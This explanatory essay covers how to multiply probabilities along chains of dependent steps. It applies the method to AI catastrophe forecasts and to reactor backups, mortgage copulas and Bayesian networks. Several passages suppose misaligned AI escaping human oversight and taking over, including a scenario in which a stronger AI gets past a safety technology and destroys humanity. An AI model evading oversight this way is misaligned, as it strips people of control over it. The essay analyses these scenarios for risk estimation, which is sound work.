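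He has also forgotten to condition on survival. By 2093 in his story, humanity has lived with superintelligence for 67 years, which suggests that it has found a way to do so safely. Suppose that one possible world in ten carries a 10% risk of disaster every year and the others carry none. The risk in the first year is 1%, as he felt. But most of the dangerous worlds have a disaster early, so by 2093 the yearly risk for a surviving humanity is about 1 in 100,000, and the risk over the whole century is 10% instead of 63%.

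Multiplying yearly probabilities is not a mistake in itself. Actuaries do it to estimate how long people will live, but they can count how many people who reached 80 went on to reach 81, and nobody has comparable figures for year 67 of superintelligence.

### Two dozen things that have to go right

A fictional dialogue on LessWrong applies the charge of multiplying stages to pessimists about AI. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues that people can correct a misaligned AI while it is weaker than they are, but not once it is stronger. In Doomimir's hypothetical example, two dozen things change between those two periods. Even if developers foresee three-quarters of them, some of their solutions will fail on the first try that matters, and nobody will have prepared for the changes they did not foresee.

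Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. With 24 separate requirements at 95% each, success looks unlikely (29%), and listing them makes anyone who expects success seem to be claiming 24 near-certainties. She compares it to an argument that nobody could build an AI that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Nobody could solve all those problems separately at the first attempt, but they weren't separate problems, and image generators now exist.

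Her point is that the requirements all depend on how well the behaviour an AI learns in one setting carries over to others. Suppose it is equally likely to carry over well, giving each requirement a 99.9% chance, or badly, giving each a 90% chance. Each requirement still has about a 95% chance overall, but the chance that all 24 hold is 53%, not 29%. That leaves a 47% chance that at least one fails.

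Doomimir replies only that it is a stupid question. Readers of the dialogue offered better answers. One pointed out that developers didn't get image generation right the first time either. Early systems produced bizarre pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does no particular harm. This reply is strong because the analogy was meant to show that many problems can be solved at once, while Doomimir worries about having only one attempt.

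Another reader thought that the developers' record should affect the estimate. A team that fixes three problems only after they appear has shown that it can repair failures, but also that it doesn't prevent them. If a fourth problem would be fatal, the team must prevent it, and its record makes that less likely. A team that had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence. Three solved problems can therefore raise or lower the probability of solving the next one, depending on whether the team prevented them or fixed them afterward.

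In a third answer, a reader suggested a route to survival that is missing from the list. If people get better at controlling AIs as fast as the AIs get more capable, the capability an AI needs to take over the world would keep rising, and the dangerous period might never begin. The reader thought this no more certain to work than alignment, but it would let humanity survive without passing all 24 tests.

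### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could escape destruction by AI and uses them to estimate the risk. In the first, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"). In the second, humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). In the third, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people reliably detect and disable any AI system that would destroy humanity. Destruction requires all four to fail at some point over the next few thousand years, and it includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy.

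The calculation correctly applies the chain rule, multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. The paper uses several imaginary forecasters as examples. The first four rows below give each forecaster's probability that a story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
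|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The paper's discussion of these results contains two small errors. For a forecaster who gives each story between 5% and 25%, it puts the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also describes the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, when in fact the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

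Although the paper argues for taking the risk seriously, the structure of its argument favours optimists. Destruction requires every survival story to fail, so giving each of the four stories a 50% chance produces a 94% chance of survival. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, and argue that optimists need to be very confident to go lower. For instance, to get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least 75%. But the same belief sounds more moderate when it is split into four numbers, because 80% for the two plateaus together takes only about 55% for each, and 75% for alignment and oversight together takes only 50% for each.

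Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight also involves a long chain. They argue that small risks from many AI systems will build up over thousands of years unless the risks are perfectly correlated. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 95% over 3,000 years. But if the risk started at 1% a year and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed 10%, however long humanity lasted. They consider whether AI will help make AI safer, and answer that danger will sometimes outpace safety as new abilities appear. That is a reason to expect the risk to fluctuate, but it would add up to near-certain destruction only if the dangerous periods kept coming without becoming much rarer or milder.

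### Do the survival stories fail together?

Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent", but later acknowledge some overlap. For example, AIs in strategic conflict with people will be harder both to align and to control. One of their own scenarios links two other stories, because an early success of oversight makes a ban less likely. In that scenario, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Nothing terrible happens, so nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

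Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, tried to quantify the dependence. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, some methods of oversight fail with it. Grossi assumed that half of oversight's 50% chance of success came from such methods. That leaves oversight a 25% chance if alignment fails, and raises the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If a third of oversight's chance depends on alignment, a third on banning research, and a third on neither, the risk is 10.4%.

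This correction applies only to forecasters who didn't assume alignment had failed when they gave oversight a 50% chance. The paper's definition of the 50% includes that assumption, so anyone who followed it has already excluded the methods that rely on aligned AI. The adjusted figures also depend on how many kinds of oversight Grossi lists, because he gives each an equal share. If he had listed ten, nine of them dependent on alignment, oversight's chance would have fallen to 5%.

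Grossi's other example of dependence is more useful because it describes a mechanism. Suppose that a frightening accident leads people to cut funding for AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would understand it less well than if research had continued, and their methods of control would be out of date. The attempted ban would therefore have made oversight less likely to work. A forecaster who imagines the ban failing has to consider whether it was tried and collapsed or was never tried at all.

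Leaving out a survival story makes the risk look too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung described a future with many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, in which the other AIs might stop any one that tried to take over. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth survival story. If it had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%.

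They also accepted that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that it was far too high. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. He could stay away for a reason not on the list, but probably won't. The comparison favours their method too much, because people have seen plenty of guests fail to turn up but have never seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

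Adding a catch-all for unknown stories doesn't solve the problem. Grossi pointed out that a catch-all with a 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%, but if it turned out to contain four stories with a 50% chance each, the risk would fall to 0.4%. He concluded that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability, or even a range. That seems too strong, since someone who finds four stories in the catch-all need not give each a 50% chance.

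In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) disputed the content of one story rather than the form of the argument. Svarc denied that Cappelen and colleagues had shown that powerful AIs would conflict destructively with humanity. States, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues replied that states deter each other because they have comparable power, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AIs. If Svarc is right, alignment deserves a higher probability, and combining the stories differently would not correct the error.

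### Writing both sides as chains

Dung proposed using both kinds of argument together. A list of steps to catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk, and a list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it leaves out other routes to survival. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

This is a good way to find missing routes but a poor way to detect hedging, because Dung calculates both bounds by multiplying probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe. Suppose each of the four survival stories has a 90% chance of failing, so the true risk is 66%. A cautious forecaster who gives each failure 70% gets 24%, so her "upper bound" is far too low. If she also hedges on the steps to catastrophe, her estimate from those steps will be too low as well, and the two estimates may agree.

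Soares's version exposes hedging better. He wanted the forecaster to list everything that must happen for catastrophe, and separately everything that must happen for survival. One or the other has to happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but hedging lowers both. If she gives three steps to catastrophe 50% each, the product is 12.5%. If she also accepts the example figures for survival, that product is 22.5%, and the total is only 35%.

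To find the other 65%, she can take the requirements one at a time. She gave humanity a 50% chance of having 20 years to prepare. If survival requires those 20 years, the probability of catastrophe is at least 50%, so her 12.5% can't be right. If it doesn't, she has to estimate the probability that humanity has less time but survives anyway, and add that to the probability of survival. She should then do the same for the steps to catastrophe, estimating the probability that it happens even though one of them fails.

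Carlsmith's original estimate implies about a 95% chance of survival. If survival required all three of Soares's conditions, Carlsmith would have to give them about 98% each on average, including the condition that humanity gets at least 20 years to prepare. He could hardly be that sure of all three, since he gave powerful AI a 65% chance of arriving by 2070. So he must think humanity would usually survive even when some of the conditions fail. Soares thinks it usually wouldn't. Neither Carlsmith's six premises nor Soares's three conditions include a probability of survival in that case.

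## How can dependence between steps be put into the calculation?

It is hard to judge the sixth step of a chain while imagining that the first five have all occurred. A forecaster can instead estimate each step by itself, then account for the dependence in a separate calculation. Engineers and financial analysts have worked this way for decades, with mixed results.

### Limits that need no model

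Even a forecaster who has no idea how the steps are related can put limits on their joint probability. The steps can't all occur more often than the least likely one does, so the smallest marginal probability is the upper limit. For the lower limit, she adds up the chances of failure. In the worst case no two steps ever fail together, and the chance that something fails is the whole sum. For n steps with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this gives

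max(0, p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps occur) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ)

The commuter gave her three steps probabilities of 80%, 70% and 70%. Their chances of failure add up to 80%, so she gets home on time on at least 20% of evenings. The upper limit is 70%, the lowest of the three probabilities. Her product estimate of 39% and her real chance of 53% both lie within these limits. If she also knows that the bus is punctual and the road clear together on 66.5% of evenings, she can treat the pair as a single step, which narrows the limits to 46.5% and 66.5%.

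| Marginal probability of each of six steps | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 85% | 10% | 38% | 85% |
| 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |

The limits rule out very little when each step is at 50%, but they are more useful when the steps are nearly certain. Anyone who gives six steps 95% each and the outcome 60% has made a mistake, however the steps are related. Here the product is also close to the bottom of the possible range, so the product can be far too low because of dependence but only slightly too high.

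### The shared-factor model

To get a single figure, the forecaster has to say how strongly the steps depend on each other. A common way is to assume that one hidden factor affects all of them. Each step gets a score made up of a shared part and a part of its own, and step i occurs if

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ < Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

Z is the shared factor, such as the strength of a candidate's opposition or the difficulty of a technical problem. It has the same value for every step, and low values are favourable. The term εᵢ (epsilon) is the luck that affects only step i. Z and all the εᵢ are independent random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

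ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score is shared and equals the correlation between any two steps' scores. The square roots keep the spread of the total score at 1 whatever ρ is. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a cut-off. The cut-off is 0 for a 50% step and 1.645 for a 95% step. Each step therefore keeps the marginal probability pᵢ that the forecaster gave it, and changing ρ affects only how often the steps succeed together.

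Once Z has a particular value z, the only thing left to vary is each step's own luck, so the steps are independent and she can multiply. She then averages the product over all values of z, giving each the weight φ(z), the height of the bell curve at that point:

P(all n steps occur) = ∫ φ(z) × q₁(z) × q₂(z) × ... × qₙ(z) dz

where qᵢ(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ)) is the chance of step i when the shared factor equals z, and the integral runs from minus infinity to infinity.

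A short simulation gives the same answer without calculus. The computer draws one value of Z for all the steps and a separate ε for each, then checks whether every score is below its cut-off. It repeats this 100,000 times. The estimate is the share of runs in which every step occurs.

| Correlation ρ | Six steps at 20% | Six steps at 50% | Six steps at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 1.6% | 74% |
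| 0.2 | 0.2% | 5.5% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 14% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 95% |

The 14% in the middle column is the result of the seven-card game, which is this model with ρ at 0.5. Dependence changes the joint probability most when the steps are unlikely. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the joint probability of six 20% steps by nearly 300, but raises the joint probability of six 95% steps by only a tenth.

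The forecaster can let the factor affect some steps more than others by replacing √ρ with a different weight for each step. The version with a single ρ can't represent negative dependence, as when an AI's open misbehaviour makes people more likely to shut it down.

### Counting dependence twice

The model takes marginal probabilities as inputs. A forecaster who has estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones should multiply her estimates instead, because they already account for the dependence.

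In the card game, the correct conditional probabilities rise from 1/2 to 6/7 and already multiply to 14%. Entering them into the model as marginal probabilities, with ρ set to 0.5, would give 33%. A critic who suspects that a chain of probabilities leaves out dependence therefore needs to check whether they are conditional or marginal before correcting the result.

Another sort of correlation concerns the estimates themselves. A forecaster may be unsure whether her numbers are right, and if one is too low, the others may be too low for the same reason. For two uncertain numbers X and Y, the average of their product is

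E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E stands for the average. Cov(X, Y), the *covariance*, is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and low together. In the earlier example, one of two equally trusted reviewers gave both steps 80% and the other gave both 20%. Averaging their overall probabilities gave 34%, while averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gave 25%, and the 9-point difference is the covariance.

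The gap grows with more steps. If the right probability for each of six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the product averages 1.6% when the six probabilities are unrelated, and 13% when they are either all 20% or all 80%. Drawing each number separately in a simulation treats the forecaster's mistakes as unrelated. In *correlated sampling*, the numbers are drawn so that they tend to be high or low together.

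Correlated sampling can also count the dependence between steps twice. If the forecaster doesn't know whether she lives in the 20% world or the 80% world, success at the first step is evidence for the 80% world. Her probability for the second step should then rise from 50% to 68%, and for the later ones to 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Multiplying these five figures by the first step's 50% gives 13%, the same as the linked draws. She can multiply these rising probabilities, or she can work out the product separately in each world and average the results, but doing both would give too high an answer.

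### "Dissolving" AI risk

A 2022 estimate of AI risk shows how much the sampling can matter. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, using questions based on Carlsmith's six premises, and put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%.

A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasts from their answers. For each forecast, it picked a new respondent at random for each question and multiplied the chosen answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no aliens. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

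The estimate for each step was drawn separately, so an artificial forecast could combine an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next. In reply to a commenter, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own answers together.

| How the answers are combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer from a random respondent | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| All six answers from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

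Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary average by nearly 80%. Apart from the effect of a few missing answers, that increase is due to covariance, since people who gave one step a high probability tended to give other steps high probabilities too. Bates warned in the essay that the method breaks down when the answers are correlated, but thought a difference of this size mattered little when people's estimates varied by a factor of ten or more.

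The type of average makes a bigger difference. The *geometric mean of the odds* converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives much more weight to tiny probabilities than the ordinary average does. One commenter imagined two advisers, one who gives each of the six steps 10% and another who gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the first adviser and 94% for the second. Someone who thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%, the ordinary average. Bates preferred the geometric mean, which is 0.4%, because the ordinary average is almost the same whether the low estimate is one in a million or 1%.

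A coin game proposed by another commenter shows why 47% is the right figure for a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. Over many games you would win 25% of them, the ordinary average of those two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who used that figure would turn down good bets.

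Bates's own results have a similar problem. The essay gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. As a commenter pointed out, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling the opinions of forecasters who know different things, and some evidence from forecasting sites supports it. Bates called the preference for it weak and cared more about the spread of the results. But drawing the answer to each step separately affects the spread too. Only 10 of the 42 respondents (24%) gave any step a probability below 10%. Some gave several such answers, and mixing scattered these across more forecasts, so about 38% of the artificial forecasts would contain at least one. A single low answer is enough to make the product small. When Bates dropped the highest and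 lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The survey also provides some evidence on whether multiplying steps lowers people's estimates. On average, respondents' direct estimates of the risk were about the same as the figure Bates got by multiplying their answers for the steps. However, they answered both kinds of question in the same survey, so one answer may have influenced the other.

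### Backup pumps

Reactor engineers have to estimate the chance that several safety systems all fail. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But the same faulty part, flood or maintenance error could disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

The simplest correction uses a number called the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If beta is 10%, each pump has a 0.1% chance of failing from a common cause and a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. The chance that both fail is then about

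0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

or 1 in 930, nearly 11 times the independent figure. Adding a third and a fourth pump would bring the independent figure down to 1 in 100 million. With the beta factor it stays at about 1 in 1,000, because the common cause disables all four. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such failures can defeat the purpose of having backups, and trace the first guidance on modelling them to a US reactor safety study of 1975.

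The beta factor also gives a conditional probability. If one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too rises from 1% to about 11%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar adjustment when it assesses a fault at a plant, by considering whether the same weakness could have affected the backup equipment. The NRC has found that this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of the fault's importance.

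PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that the method assumes a common cause disables every component in the group. A real common cause might disable only two or three components in a group of four. Analysts of US reactors therefore often use *alpha factors*, which give the share of failures that involve one component, two components and so on. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause figures from data through 2020. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides general starting values for alpha factors.

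Reactor analysts can estimate a beta factor from failure counts because pumps and valves fail often enough, but forecasters have no comparable data for the steps to an AI takeover.

### One correlation for a pool of mortgages

Before 2008, banks used the shared-factor model to value securities that depended on large pools of mortgages and other loans. Statisticians call this model a *Gaussian copula*. A copula is a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, and "Gaussian" refers to the bell curve. In 2000, David Li, a quantitative analyst, proposed using it for loan defaults. The standard version used the same correlation for every pair of loans.

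That one number could decide whether a security looked safe. Suppose a very large pool contains mortgages that each have a 5% chance of default, and the best-protected investors lose money only if more than 20% of the borrowers default. With a correlation of 0.05, this happens about 1 time in 9,000. With a correlation of 0.2, it happens 1 time in 43, about 200 times as often, even though each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default.

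Analysts underestimated the correlation between mortgage defaults because they relied heavily on data from years when US house prices were rising almost everywhere and few borrowers defaulted together. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted together, and securities with top credit ratings lost much of their value. Many individual loans were also more likely to default than the models assumed, because lenders had relaxed their standards.

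Even an accurate correlation between each pair of steps doesn't determine how often all the steps occur. Suppose six steps each have a 50% chance, and any two of them occur together a third of the time. Three different kinds of shared cause could produce those probabilities.

| Shared cause | Chance that all six occur |
|---|---|
| Half the time each step has a 79% chance, and otherwise 21% | 12% |
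| Bell-curve factor with ρ at 0.5 | 14% |
| A third of the time all six succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent | 18% |

Even with perfect data on every step and every pair of steps, a forecaster could not tell which row was right. The rows differ by half here, and the differences tend to grow with more steps.

### Bayesian networks

A forecaster can specify which steps affect which, instead of giving every pair the same correlation. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes' outcomes.

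The commuter's network has one arrow, from the road to the bus, and none to or from her meeting. The road is clear on 70% of evenings. The bus is punctual on 95% of evenings when the road is clear and 12% when it is jammed, which makes 70% overall. These figures give the same 53% chance of getting home on time as before, but the network also gives probabilities that her chain can't. If the bus is late tonight, for instance, there is an 88% chance that the road is jammed.

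Accounting for dependence can require many probability estimates. If each of six steps depends on all the earlier ones, a forecaster needs 63, because the sixth step alone needs one for each of the 32 combinations of earlier successes and failures. If the steps depend only on one hidden yes-or-no cause, 13 are enough, one for the cause and two for each step. If the outcome requires every step to succeed, six are enough, because the forecaster can ignore every combination in which an earlier step has failed.

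*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to decide when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably risky, and illustrates the idea with phishing. A standard network can't contain loops, though, so it doesn't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### Recent models of AI risk

Some AI risk models now include dependence between steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from AI misuse by combining the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. It breaks the chance of success into a chain of steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray,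 Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

A model of ransomware attacks combines experts' estimates in a way that avoids the main problem with Bates's sampling. Nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert and takes every number from that expert's answers, so it never combines an optimist's figure for one step with a pessimist's figure for the next. But the method doesn't link errors within one expert's answers, so it doesn't capture an expert's doubt about whether all of their own figures are too low.

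In the cyberattack models, the experts condition each step only on the one before it. This is safe if completing a step implies having completed all the earlier ones, as it often does in an attack that proceeds in order. Otherwise, the method can miss much of the dependence. In the card game, if we know only that Trump passed the previous stage, his chance of passing the next is 2/3 at every stage after the first. Multiplying 1/2 by five factors of 2/3 gives a 6.6% chance of passing all six stages, less than half the correct 14%.

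The models include one shared cause, the AI's capability. The experts give their estimates for an AI that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, so a more capable AI can raise the chance of success at several steps at once. Murray and colleagues considered using copulas for shared causes they couldn't identify, but left them out for simplicity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the available tools and describes them as highly flexible.

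The models also leave out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. More people will presumably attempt an attack that is likely to work. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, there are 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. In the other, there are 1,000 attempts, each with a 5% chance. The average number of successful attacks across the two cases is 25.5. Multiplying the average number of attempts (550) by the average chance of success (3%) gives only 16.5.

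A calculation can also leave out routes to the outcome. A Bayesian network can account for these with a *leak*, the probability that the outcome happens through a cause that isn't in the diagram. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero, again for simplicity, but acknowledged that they hadn't included every path to a successful attack. They also advised against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

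*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models assume independence, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. According to the paper, modellers hesitate to include such links because every correlation is another uncertain number, and together they can add more uncertainty than they remove. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that could be related, and one with ten has 45.

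### Where the correlations come from

When there are no data on how strongly the steps depend on each other, people have to estimate it. In two experiments published in 2000, Robert Clemen, Gregory Fischer and Robert Winkler compared six ways of asking for these estimates. Asking directly for a correlation produced more accurate estimates than the other methods, and people found it easier.

Correlations that people judge one pair at a time can contradict each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Someone who considers only A and C might well estimate zero. With 45 pairs, there are many chances to make this mistake.

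A forecaster can avoid most of these judgements by assuming one shared factor and estimating a single conditional probability. Suppose she gives each of six steps a 50% chance, then estimates how likely the second would be if the first occurred. An estimate of 60% implies a ρ of 0.31 and an 8% chance that all six occur, while 75% implies a ρ of 0.71 and a 23% chance. This estimate is much easier to make than the sixth conditional probability in a chain, but raising it from 60% to 75% nearly triples the result. The estimate also depends on the same ability to imagine a success and revise other beliefs, which people may lack.

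A correlation also can't correct bad marginal probabilities. If six steps should each get 95% and ρ is 0.5, their joint probability is 81%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets 57%, even with the right correlation. If she raises ρ until the answer looks right, the model only reproduces her direct estimate.

Forecasters of catastrophe also have no record to check the correlation against. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that modellers can compare flood predictions with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes they model have never happened. The paper recommends testing how much the answer changes when the uncertain inputs change, and comparing models that rest on different assumptions. For six steps at 50%, a forecaster who can say only that ρ is between 0.2 and 0.8 should report a range of about 5% to 27%.
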